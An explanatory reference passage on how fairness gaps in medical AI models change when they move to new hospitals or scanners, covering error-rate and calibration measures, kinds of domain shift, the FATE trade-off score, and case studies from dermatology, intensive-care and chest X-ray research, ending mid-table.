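# Fairness of medical AI at new hospitals and on new devices, and what fairness-accuracy scores such as FATE measure

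## Fairness gaps, domain shift and trade-off scores

A clinical prediction model uses a scan, photograph or health record to estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a disease. Developers usually report a model's average performance, which can hide differences between subgroups (patients who share an attribute such as sex, age band, race or skin tone). *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 63 studies of this problem in medical imaging. Most of the studies that compared subgroups found significant disparities.

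A model that treats two groups alike at the hospital where it was developed can also treat them differently at another hospital, or on a new scanner in the same building. The review lists this mismatch between development and use among the sources of unfairness. Researchers have developed many techniques for narrowing differences between groups, and since 2023 some have ranked these techniques by a single score, Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off Efficiency (FATE), which combines accuracy and fairness. Whether such a score is informative about a move to a new site depends on what it measures, so this section explains the measures first.

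### Measuring a gap

Suppose a model scores images from 2,000 patients, half in group A and half in group B, and the clinic flags everyone whose score reaches a fixed threshold. The counts are made up for illustration.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 100 |
| – flagged | 180 | 80 |
| – missed | 20 | 20 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 900 |
| – flagged | 80 | 90 |
| – cleared | 720 | 810 |

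Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags: 90% in group A and 80% in group B. The rest is the false-negative rate, 10% and 20%. So the model misses ill patients in group B at twice the rate, although it misses 20 people in each group. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags, here 10% in both groups. (Specificity, the share it correctly clears, is 90%.)

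A fairness gap is the difference between subgroups in a stated performance measure, and its size depends on the measure. In this table, the gap is 10 points for sensitivity, zero for the false-positive rate, and one point (90% against 89%) for accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. The accuracy gap is small because most of the patients are healthy.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds, the field's best-known fairness standard, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires the false positive and false negative rates to be the same in every subgroup. The results in the table fail this standard because sensitivity differs between subgroups. A perfect model always meets it, but as Hardt and colleagues point out, so does a useless model that flags nobody. A fairness score based only on equalised odds would therefore rate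 both models equally.

All of this depends on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, but a doctor following the model would then advise even women at extreme risk against advanced surgery.

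Such a division destroys calibration. In a calibrated model, about 20% of the patients who are given a risk of 20% turn out to be ill. On data from 894 women, ADNEX ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.91, but it underestimated their risk. There were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

A model that is calibrated in two groups will generally have different error rates in them. In another illustrative case, a model sorts patients into two risk levels, 10% and 50%. Both figures are exactly right in both groups, and the clinic flags everyone at 50%. Group A has 500 patients at each level, so 300 are ill (50 plus 250), and the clinic flags 250 of them, a sensitivity of 83%. Group B has 900 patients at the lower level and 100 at the higher, so 140 are ill (90 plus 50), and the clinic flags 50 of them, a sensitivity of 36%. The gap in sensitivity is nearly 48 points, even though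 each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

This is the core of the objection that Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) raise in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. When groups really differ in health, even the best possible predictor will usually perform unequally across them, so equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. They add that error rates do match if the disease looks the same in both groups, only its frequency differs, and the model does not use group membership. Even then, a flagged patient's chance of being ill differs between the groups. If group B's sensitivity in the table were raised to 90%, the model would satisfy equalised odds, but a flagged patient would have a 69% chance of being ill in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

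A fairness gap at a new hospital therefore does not prove that the model has broken. The ill patients the model misses are just as badly off either way, but if it has not broken, the gap needs a different remedy, because refitting the model to the same information would not close it.

### What changes at a new hospital

Domain shift, or distribution shift, is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is used on. The source is the site or device where the model was developed, and the target is the new site or device where it is used. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) divide the shifts in imaging into five kinds.

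Population shift is a change in patient characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and habits. In theory it is the mildest kind of shift. The model remains valid if images relate to labels in the same way as before and the training data covered patients like the new ones. It may not be valid for kinds of patient missing from the training data. Even a valid model can show a new gap if the mix of high-risk and low-risk patients changes in one group but not the other, as in the two-level example.

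Prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is from one dataset to another, and it can be very large. In the test data of *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third collection. The same accuracy figure would therefore mean something different in each dataset.

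Annotation shift is a change in how people assign labels. One hospital may use a different grading scale, or have trainees do the labeling that senior radiologists do elsewhere. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them. A fairness gap measured against inconsistent labels may come partly from the labels themselves.

Acquisition shift comes from differences in scanner, resolution, contrast or imaging protocol. In the fifth kind, manifestation shift, the same disease takes a different physical form in the new patients. Correcting for it requires strong assumptions about how the forms differ.

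Which of these shifts can arise depends partly on where the labels come from. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would stay the same. In that case the disease causes the appearance, and the shifts to look for are in prevalence and manifestation. A dermatologist's diagnosis from the photograph would change, which points to population and annotation shift. Acquisition shift can occur in either case. Biopsy labels also introduce a selection problem, because doctors only biopsy lesions that already look suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied lesions misrepresents skin lesions in general.

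The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) uses two more terms for shifts that involve groups. "Demographic shift" is a change in the proportions of the groups. "Dependence shift" is a change in the link between group and label, as when a disease is equally common in men and women at one hospital but not at another. A change in proportions alone changes the overall average but not each group's error rates, unless the target includes a group absent from the source.

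A model that moves to a new site rarely faces only one kind of shift. Castro and colleagues describe a brain-tumour model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients, then used in a clinic with weaker scanners and a different age range. If a fairness gap appears at the clinic, comparing the two sites is not enough to tell which change caused it.

### A new scanner and an old threshold

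Acquisition shift is the easiest kind of shift to follow step by step, because the patients and their diseases can stay the same. The following calculation was also made for this reference and is not a published result.

Suppose that in both groups, the scores of ill patients follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 1.28 above the threshold. In each group, 90% of these scores lie above the threshold, so sensitivity is 90% and the gap between the groups is zero. The hospital then replaces its scanner, and the new images lower every score by 0.2 in group A and by 0.6 in group B. The means are now 1.08 and 0.68 above the threshold, and sensitivity falls to 86% in group A and 75% in group B.

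| | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| New scanner, same threshold | 86% | 75% | 11 points |
| New scanner, threshold 0.4 lower for everyone | 93% | 86% | 7 points |

The model used to miss 10 of every 100 ill patients in each group. It now misses 14 in group A and 25 in group B, although the model itself hasn't changed. If the hospital resets the threshold for everyone (last row), average sensitivity returns to about 90%, but most of the gap remains.

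The usual summary figures would barely show the problem. Suppose that healthy patients' scores have the same spread, start 1.28 below the threshold and fall by the same amounts. The ranking of patients within each group does not change, so the AUC in each group stays at 0.965. The AUC for the two groups pooled in equal numbers falls only slightly, to 0.962. If one patient in ten is ill, accuracy rises from 90% to nearly 94%, because lower scores mean fewer false alarms and most patients are healthy. Accuracy rises more in group B (to 95%) than in group A (to 92%), so the gap would suggest that the new scanner favours group B, although illness in that group is now missed more often.

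Drifting thresholds are well documented. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a threshold for a breast-cancer model on one maker's scanner, then applied it to images from three other makers. The AUC held up, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. They largely restored the balance by realigning the new scores with the old ones, without using any diagnoses. On one scanner, the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) rose from 0.30 to 0.65. On the other two it hardly moved, from 0.60 to 0.59 and from 0.64 to 0.64, although the balance there had drifted too. A sum of two rates can stay the same when one rises and the other falls, and a score that adds accuracy and fairness has the same weakness.

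The same thing happened in live use to Google's mammography system. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran it silently at two London screening services, with a threshold chosen from older data. The AUC was 0.98, as in the retrospective study, but the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. In the retrospective data, the recall rate was 10.9% on a newer scanner model and 6.3% on an older one from the same manufacturer. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* found a similar problem outside mammography. Thresholds that gave at least 90% sensitivity on one dataset gave 74% to 97% on others, all from the same vendor's machines.

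Hospitals cannot easily avoid such changes. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected data on 498 British machines and found seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. They also cite a study in which a software upgrade whose effect was hardly visible to the eye roughly quadrupled the number of women an AI system recalled.

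These figures do not show that scores fall further in one group than in the other, which is what creates the gap in the example. That could easily happen, because some mammography software adjusts its processing to the content of each image, and bodies differ. Poorer patients may also be examined on older or cheaper equipment more often. But it need not happen. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic demographic disparities in their retrospective data, though some subgroups had too few cancers for firm conclusions. Only results for each group can show how unequally a real change of device or hospital affects them.

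### One number for accuracy and fairness

When a developer tries to shrink a fairness gap, the result is a mitigated model, which can be compared with the baseline model that ordinary training produced. Usually someone has to choose among several mitigated models. One may have a smaller gap and lower accuracy, while another has slightly better accuracy and nearly the same gap.

The performance gap between groups is a poor guide to fairness on its own. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) illustrate this with coin tosses in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*. If a model is right 90% of the time in group A and 80% in group B, replacing half its answers with coin tosses lowers accuracy to 70% and 65%, which halves the gap. Replacing all of them closes the gap but makes the model useless. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off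 without helping the other is called levelling down, and in this example both groups end up worse off. Ferrante and Echeveste recommend reporting each group's performance beside the gap.

Accuracy alone is no better, as the scanner example showed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced FATE in *FairAdaBN*, a paper on skin-disease classification. They observed that most mitigation methods reduce overall performance to improve fairness, and that the common fairness measures don't account for that loss. They wanted a score that would make researchers consider both, and they advised reading it alongside the separate measures of performance and fairness.

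There are three main ways to compare models on both accuracy and fairness. A relative-change score, such as FATE, compares a bias-mitigated model with a baseline by adding the percentage change in accuracy to the percentage reduction in the fairness gap. A scaled score takes overall performance and lowers it according to how far subgroup performance differs from it. A Pareto front keeps accuracy and fairness separate and shows the models for which neither can improve without the other getting worse.

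The first two each produce a single number, which makes ranking easy but doesn't show who gained and who lost. That may be tolerable when every candidate is tested on the same patients with the same device. When a model moves to a new hospital, the patients, labels and images can all change at once. This raises the questions of when gaps between groups grow after such a move, and whether a score of this kind would show it.

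## Skin and intensive-care models moved to new sites

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that identifies skin conditions and one that predicts long stays in intensive care on patients unlike those in their training data. Some gaps between groups grew for both models, and the researchers then tried to find out which differences between the sites were responsible.

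### A skin model in Colombia, Australia and New Zealand

The skin model takes one to six photographs of a patient's skin, plus age and sex, and classifies the case as one of 26 common conditions or "other". The team trained it on 12,024 adult cases from a US teledermatology service with 17 sites in two states. They tested it on 1,924 other cases from the same service, 1,843 cases from Colombia, and 21,661 cases from skin-cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. They counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

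| Age | US | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| All cases | 88.5% | 79.4% | 70.9% |
| Largest gap between age bands | 1.05 points | 12.86 points | 21.3 points |

A fairness check on the US data would have found almost no accuracy gap between age groups. In Colombia the gap was twelve times as large, because accuracy fell much more for older patients than for younger ones. In the Australian and New Zealand clinics, accuracy was about the same as in the US for patients under 30 but more than 21 points lower for those over 65.

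Results from 544 children, a group absent from the training data, raise the Colombian average. The model was more accurate on them (85.3%) than on any adult age band. Without them, overall accuracy would be 76.9%. The reported 12.86-point gap excludes the children, and including them would widen it to 16.3 points. The 76.9% and 16.3-point figures were calculated for this reference.

One gap rose sharply when the model moved from the US to Colombia, but the gaps by sex and skin type stayed about the same size. The model was 1.2 points more accurate for women in the US data and 0.8 points more accurate for men in Colombia. Across Fitzpatrick skin types, which run from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), the largest gap was 6 points in the US and 5.5 in Colombia, although the group with the darkest skin had only 53 US cases and 131 Colombian ones.

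The age gap may exist because older patients at the new sites have different diseases. Melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, for example, are more common in the skin-cancer clinics than in the US service. There is other evidence that disease mix matters a great deal. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) found only a small effect of skin tone in a public image set. It cites work by Rikhye and colleagues in which the mix of conditions, rather than demographics, drove the differences in error in a commercial teledermatology system.

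Disease mix can't be the whole explanation, though, because the age pattern also changed within single conditions, where a change in mix alone should have left it roughly the same. For seborrhoeic keratosis, a common harmless growth, accuracy differed by only 4 points across age bands in the US. In Australia and New Zealand it differed by 32 points and rose with age. For moles, accuracy fell with age in both places, and the spread grew from 24 points in the US to 39 in Australia and New Zealand. Some of these subgroups are small.

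### Testing which parts of the data shifted

To look for other causes, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Age and sex affect which conditions people get and how their skin looks, and the condition affects the photographs. The researchers then added a variable for the site. An arrow from the site to another variable means that the second variable's distribution differs between the two sites even when its other causes are the same.

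The arrows correspond to the shifts that Castro and colleagues describe. An arrow from the site to age and sex means a population shift, an arrow to the condition means a prevalence or annotation shift, and an arrow to the photographs can mean an acquisition shift.

Simply comparing the two datasets does not reveal the arrows. Suppose that 10% of younger patients and 40% of older ones have some condition at both sites, but that older patients make up 20% of cases at the source and 50% at the target. The condition then affects 16% of patients at the source and 25% at the target, even though the site has no direct effect on it. The remedy is to reweight the patients. If each patient counts in inverse proportion to the share of their age group at their site, both age groups carry equal weight, and the condition affects 25% at both sites. Any difference that remained after this step would point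 to an arrow from the site to the condition. (The numbers are made up for illustration.)

When there are many causes at once, the weights can't be read from a table, so Schrouff and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a patient's site from the causes and calculated the weights from its probabilities. They used a t-test to compare the weighted averages, and repeated it over many random resamples. Photographs contain too many numbers to compare directly, so they compared the output of a model that predicts the condition from the photographs.

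They checked the method on known shifts. When they compared the US data with itself, the tests gave false alarms between 2% and 8.5% of the time, against an intended 5%. When they removed some of the younger acne patients from one copy of the data, the tests detected the changes in age and in acne, and correctly found no change in the photographs.

For Colombia, the tests found all three arrows:

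- **Age and sex:** the median age was 44, compared with 40 in the US. The balance of the sexes was similar.
- **Conditions:** after reweighting for age and sex, 3 of the 27 categories differed significantly in frequency.
- **Photographs:** these differed even after reweighting for condition, age and sex. Among older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, for example, the median number of photographs per case was five in Colombia and three in the US.

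The tests are better at finding a shift than at ruling one out. They compare averages, so they can miss a change that leaves the average the same, and small samples make them weaker still. They also depend on the diagram being correct, and the authors call theirs purely illustrative. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a later method that needs no detailed diagram. It first tests whether performance has dropped unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know.

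### When a fairness gap carries over

The diagram matters because it determines which properties of a model are guaranteed to survive a move. Schrouff and colleagues give a condition for each of three properties:

- **Error for a given input** stays the same if patients with identical inputs have the same chance of each diagnosis at both sites.
- **The demographic parity gap** stays the same if the inputs have the same distribution at both sites within each group. Demographic parity means that the model flags the same share of every group.
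- **The equalised-odds gap** stays the same if the inputs have the same distribution at both sites among patients who share both a group and a diagnosis.

The guarantee about error applies only to patients with the same inputs, so a group's average accuracy can still fall if more of its members at the new site are hard to diagnose.

The table applies these conditions to a model that uses photographs, age and sex. The first three rows were derived from the diagram for this reference.

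| What differs between the sites | Error for a given input | Demographic parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of ages and sexes | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Only how common each condition is at a given age and sex | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Only how a condition looks in the photographs | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
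| All three, as in Colombia | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A change in the patient mix is harmless in this sense because the model treats a 70-year-old woman with a given disease just as it did before. A change in the photographs is the most damaging, since the same picture may now indicate a different disease. In Colombia all three conditions fail. That doesn't prove that every gap must grow, and the sex gap did not. But the developers could not have known from the US results what to expect.

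*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the conditions and proposed building models only from inputs that satisfy them. Its example is a simulated flu test that uses body temperature, exposure to the virus and age group. Sites measure temperature differently, so a model that relies on it loses accuracy when it moves to a new site. Dropping temperature keeps accuracy stable but makes the error rates of adults and children more unequal, because the model can then use only exposure and age. In the simulation, adding a fairness constraint during training at the source site solved both problems. More generally, adapting a model to a new site for accuracy alone can make it less fair.

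### An intensive-care model moved within one hospital

The second model uses records from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay will last more than three days. The data come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and cover 2001 to 2012. Schrouff and colleagues trained and tested the model on 17,641 patients from the general medical, surgical and trauma units, then tested it on 10,442 patients from two heart units. This matters in practice because more than half of US hospitals with intensive care have a single unit for all patients.

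| Group | General units | Heart units |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| Women | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Men | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| 18–29 | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| 30–44 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| 45–64 | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| 65–89 | 76.6% | 77.2% |

Overall accuracy rose slightly, but the gap between men and women grew from about 1 point (1.4 by the figures in the table) to 2.7. A hospital that watched only the average would have missed this. The gap grew because men gained 1.5 points and women almost nothing, so neither sex was worse off than in the general units. The gap in equalised odds did not change significantly for age or sex.

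The largest accuracy gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but the order of the groups changed, which the size of the gap alone doesn't show. The paper describes patients aged 45–64 as under-served in the general units and over-served in the heart units. "Under-served" is a little strong, since the model's accuracy for them in the general units was almost average, though 4 to 5 points lower than for younger adults. In the heart units, its accuracy for them was 3.5 points above average and higher than for the youngest group.

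The tests again found several shifts at once. Patients in the heart units were older, more often men (65% compared with 50%), and had different earlier illnesses and treatments. The tests found no direct effect of the unit on test results, vital signs or length of stay. This is weak evidence that no effect exists, because a classifier could identify the kind of unit from a patient's treatments and history 87% of the time. Few patients were therefore comparable across units, and the authors warn that the test may lack power. They suspect that the underlying cause is the reason for admission, which affects everything else and is not an input to the model.

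### What the remedies did

Schrouff and colleagues applied a standard fairness fix to the intensive-care model, adjusting its predictions after training so that error rates would match across age bands in the general units. In those units, the equalised-odds gap fell to practically zero, and the accuracy gap between age bands shrank from 7 points to 0.8.

In the heart units, the same fix widened the equalised-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap from 7 points to 11.4. A version that aimed at demographic parity also worked in the general units but slightly widened the gap in the heart units, from 0.066 to 0.078. A likely reason is that the adjustment corrected for the pattern in the general units, and the heart units had a different one. A developer who compared the two versions on source data would have chosen the one that was less fair after the move.

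The researchers trained a new version of the skin model on more varied data, adding the Australian and New Zealand cases to the US ones, and tested it in Colombia. The difference in overall accuracy between source and target shrank, but the age gap in Colombia was still 11.4 points. This figure appears to count only the model's single best guess, so the comparable gap for the original model is 11.5 points, not 12.86. The added data also created a new mismatch by making cancers more common in the training set than in Colombia.

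Singh and colleagues' method of choosing only safe inputs was not an option either. It does not allow for a direct effect of the site on the diagnosis, which rules it out for the skin model. For the intensive-care model, no input satisfies the method's conditions, so the model would have nothing to predict from. Schrouff and colleagues instead recommend steps outside the algorithm, such as collecting data early from the places where the model will be used and running the model silently there before it affects care.

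The most common advice is still to add data from other hospitals. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this more systematically in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using 12 US hospitals from eICU, a large public database of intensive-care records. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its own patients, added 1,000 from another hospital, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group. On average, accuracy for Black patients rose by 4.2 points with the best choice of added hospital and fell by 4.1 points with the worst. At one hospital, every addition raised accuracy for Black and White patients, but nearly all of them lowered it for patients recorded as "Other".

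The usual rules for choosing data, which consider the number of patients from a group and the similarity of the two hospitals, did not predict whether an addition would improve that group's accuracy. The best predictor was the gap between the share of the group's patients the model flagged and the share who had the outcome. This makes sense because a model that flags 30% of a group when only 10% have the outcome must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. But measuring the gap requires outcome data from the target hospital.

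These results are noisy. Each test set had 400 patients, and at that one hospital only about 21 of them were in the "Other" group, so a single patient changes that group's result by almost 5 points. Tan and colleagues conclude that recalibrating the model after adding data improves the worst cases, but their averages support this only for White patients. For the "Other" group, the worst-case loss grew from 3.4 points to 13.

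### Mortality predictions across ten hospitals

In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and colleagues (2022) used the same database to study how fairness varies when a model moves between many pairs of hospitals. The data covered 70,126 intensive-care stays at 179 US hospitals, from which they chose the ten hospitals with the most stays. They trained a logistic regression, a simple type of model, at each of the ten to predict death in hospital and tested it at the others. Each model used 14 standard inputs, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, but not race. They trained every model on the same number of patients, so differences in sample size could not explain the results.

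The team measured the AUC, the calibration slope and a fairness gap. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the model's predicted risks are too extreme, overstating high risks and understating low ones. The fairness gap was the difference in false-negative rate (here, the share of deaths the model missed) between Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, grouped together, and all other patients.

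| | Median across hospital pairs | Middle half of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.801 | 0.778 to 0.832 |
| Calibration slope | 0.853 | 0.725 to 0.983 |
| Difference in false-negative rate | 9.3 points | 4.6 to 16.8 points |

The AUC varied fairly little, but the racial difference in missed deaths varied several-fold. Some moves to a new hospital disadvantaged the minority group, and others disadvantaged the majority. Hospitals with poor fairness did not reliably have a poor AUC or poor calibration, so a hospital that checks only a new model's accuracy and calibration learns little about its fairness.

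Some of this variation must be due to chance. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 minority patients. At the typical death rates in the data (3.9% to 9.3%), three to seven of them would have died, so a single missed death would change the false-negative rate by 14 to 33 percentage points (a calculation made for this reference). Averaging over 100 random subsamples, as the authors did, can't remove that uncertainty because the subsamples draw on the same few patients. The authors acknowledge that combining three minority groups also hides which of them is affected.

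The hospitals were then pooled into four US regions, with 5,000 patients from each used for training. The calibration slope rose to 0.968, close to ideal. Disparities remained, but the median difference in false-negative rates fell from 9.3 points to 4.0. For the move from the Midwest to the West, the estimated difference was 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from −7.7 to 17.4, which is too wide to show which group was worse off.

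Their causal analysis may explain why fairness might change separately from accuracy. Race was directly linked to nine of the inputs, and four of those also varied between hospitals. The relationship between a vital sign and the risk of death, for example, may therefore hold for a group at one hospital but not for the same group at another. The authors stress that race here is partly a proxy for differences in care and living conditions, which the database does not record.

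Some group differences are more stable. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a mortality model for 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals. The model's performance varied with age but was consistent across the sexes.

### When unequal performance is expected

All these studies treat a difference in performance between groups as a warning sign. Pfohl and colleagues object to this and work out when even the best possible model should show such a difference.

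Sometimes groups differ in their risk factors, but people with the same risk factors have the same risk. The best model then needs no information about group membership. In other cases, people with the same recorded inputs have different risks depending on their group, perhaps because the records leave something out. A model that ignores group membership will then be miscalibrated for some groups, and adding group membership generally improves predictions. Whether to use an attribute such as race therefore depends on which case applies, and a table of accuracy by group is not enough to determine that.

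Selected samples are worse, because the data can hide the problem. In one of their simulations, the dataset includes 80% of healthy people from both groups, but 50% of ill people from the first group and only 25% from the second. Something similar could happen if one group had poorer access to diagnosis. Patients whose true risk is 20% would then appear to have a risk of 13.5% in the first group and 7.2% in the second (calculated for this reference from the simulation's settings). A model that learned those figures would look perfectly calibrated in both groups on any test set collected in the same way, while badly underestimating risk in the second. Detecting the error requires outside knowledge of how patients got into the dataset, because no fairness check on that data could reveal it.

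Pfohl and colleagues propose keeping the subgroup tables and adding "controlled evaluation". This method estimates how well the model would perform on the whole population if that population resembled the subgroup in a chosen respect, such as inputs, disease frequency or predicted risks. If the subgroup's actual performance matches this estimate, the chosen factor explains the gap in performance between the subgroup and the whole population.

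The two-level example from the previous section shows how it works. There the model sorted patients into risks of 10% and 50%, and sensitivity was 83% in group A and 36% in group B. Reweighting all the patients to have group B's mix of risk levels gives an expected sensitivity of 36%, exactly what group B has, so the mix of risks explains the whole gap. Now suppose that the model is wrong about group B, and that its "10%" patients there really have a risk of 20%. Group B's sensitivity falls to 22%, and the reweighted figure is 25%. The remaining 3 to 4 points are a sign that the scores mean different things in the two groups. (This calculation was also made for this reference.)

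A serious weakness of the method, which the authors point out, is that a poor model can pass. If a model ignores group membership and risk depends only on the inputs, then controlling for the inputs makes any gap disappear, however bad the model is. A model could perform badly for a group because it never learned that group's typical symptoms, and the test would attribute the gap to those symptoms. The evidence so far comes from simulations and US census data on income and health insurance, not from clinical models. The method seems most useful as a second step, after a subgroup table has shown a gap, to help decide whether to repair the model.

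Schrouff and colleagues' results for single conditions roughly apply the same idea, since they hold the diagnosis fixed. Large gaps between age groups remained, so changes in how common each disease was do not fully explain the skin model's results.

### LesionTABE on internal and external images

Research on fairer skin models increasingly includes a test on outside data. In *LesionTABE*, Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu (2026) compared TABE, FairDisCo and VAE, three methods for reducing skin-tone bias. TABE trains a model to recognise the disease while making it hard for a second network to recover the patient's skin tone from the model's internal representation of the image. The team combined each method with two ways of turning images into features, the general-purpose image network ResNet-152 and LesionCLIP, which was trained on skin lesions. LesionTABE combines TABE with LesionCLIP.

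Every model was trained on the image collection Fitzpatrick17k. The external test for cancer detection used PAD-UFES, a set of smartphone photographs. The fairness score is the lowest sensitivity of any skin-tone group divided by the highest, averaged over malignant and benign lesions. A score of 1 means that sensitivity is the same for every skin-tone group.

| Method | ResNet-152, internal | ResNet-152, external | LesionCLIP, internal | LesionCLIP, external |
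|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| FairDisCo | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| TABE | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| VAE | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

Every model scored much worse on the external images, and the ranking changed as well. With ResNet-152, FairDisCo was the fairest method on the internal images but the least fair on the external ones, behind even the baseline. The intensive-care example showed the same problem, since the fix that looked best at the source site did harm at the target site.

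LesionTABE's reported 34% improvement in fairness is based on its external score of 0.56 against 0.42 for the ResNet-152 baseline, so it includes the benefit of switching to LesionCLIP. Against the LesionCLIP baseline of 0.47, the improvement from TABE itself is 19%. LesionTABE's score still fell from 0.82 on its own dataset to 0.56 externally. Its external balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis) was 71.8%, a relative gain of 5% over the ResNet-152 baseline.

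For telling eczema from psoriasis, the team used a different external dataset, SCIN, and measured fairness by dividing the lowest balanced accuracy of any skin-tone group by the highest. LesionTABE scored 0.80 externally, compared with 0.64 for the ResNet-152 baseline and 0.71 for the LesionCLIP baseline. Its internal score on this task was lower, at 0.59, but that score varied so much between data splits (a standard deviation of 0.34) that the difference may mean little. FairDisCo with LesionCLIP scored 0.92 externally, but its accuracy was lower.

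The cancer results include very few patients with dark skin. PAD-UFES has 1,090 malignant cases, of which five are skin type V and one is type VI. If the score treats the six types separately, the sensitivity for type VI can only be 0% or 100%. Missing that one cancer would then make the malignant half of the score zero and cap the total at 0.5, even if the model detected the other 1,089.

The number of groups affects such scores too. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) tested the same models with patients divided into three skin-tone groups and then into six. The largest gap in sensitivity between groups rose from 26 to 35 points for one model and from 10 to 20 for another. Part of the increase is arithmetic, because a broad group's sensitivity is an average over the narrower groups inside it, so splitting groups can widen the largest gap but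 never narrow it. Smaller groups also give noisier estimates, which widen the gap further. Fairness scores from two sites are therefore comparable only if both use the same groups and each group has enough patients.

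## Chest X-ray models tested on outside datasets

Developers usually have to choose among several candidate models before seeing any data from the next hospital, so they need to know whether the fairest model at the original hospital tends to stay the fairest at others. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on images from one Boston hospital and tested them on five datasets from other places. The models that were most accurate in Boston were generally the most accurate outside too, but a model's fairness in Boston was a much less reliable guide to its fairness elsewhere.

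### The models and the datasets

The training images came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from the same hospital as the intensive-care records in the previous section. The four tasks were to recognise an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and an X-ray with nothing wrong ("No Finding"). The team studied four attributes: age, sex, race, and sex and race together. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, they trained 216 models, using six training methods, 12 technical settings and three random starts.

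Two of the six methods, ordinary training and weight averaging, ignore groups. Ordinary training minimises the average error, and weight averaging smooths the model by averaging its weights over the course of training. ReSample shows the model every group equally often, and GroupDRO gives extra weight to whichever group currently has the largest error. DANN tries to remove demographic information from the model's internal features, much as TABE did with skin tone in the previous section. CDANN does the same separately within each diagnosis.

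Yang and colleagues measured the fairness gap between patients aged 80–100 and those aged 18–40, White and Black patients, women and men, and White men and Black women. They compared rates of the error most likely to delay treatment, which is a false negative for the three diseases and a false positive for "No Finding". A positive result for "No Finding" means that the model labels the X-ray normal, so a false positive is an ill patient whom the model clears.

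| Dataset | Place | Images | Effusion | Pneumothorax | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (source) | Boston | 357,167 | 20.0% | 3.4% | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 222,792 | 38.6% | 8.7% | Yes |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | 11.9% | 4.7% | No |
| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | – | 28.4% | No |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 5.9% | 0.3% | No |
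| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 7.5% | 0.7% | No |

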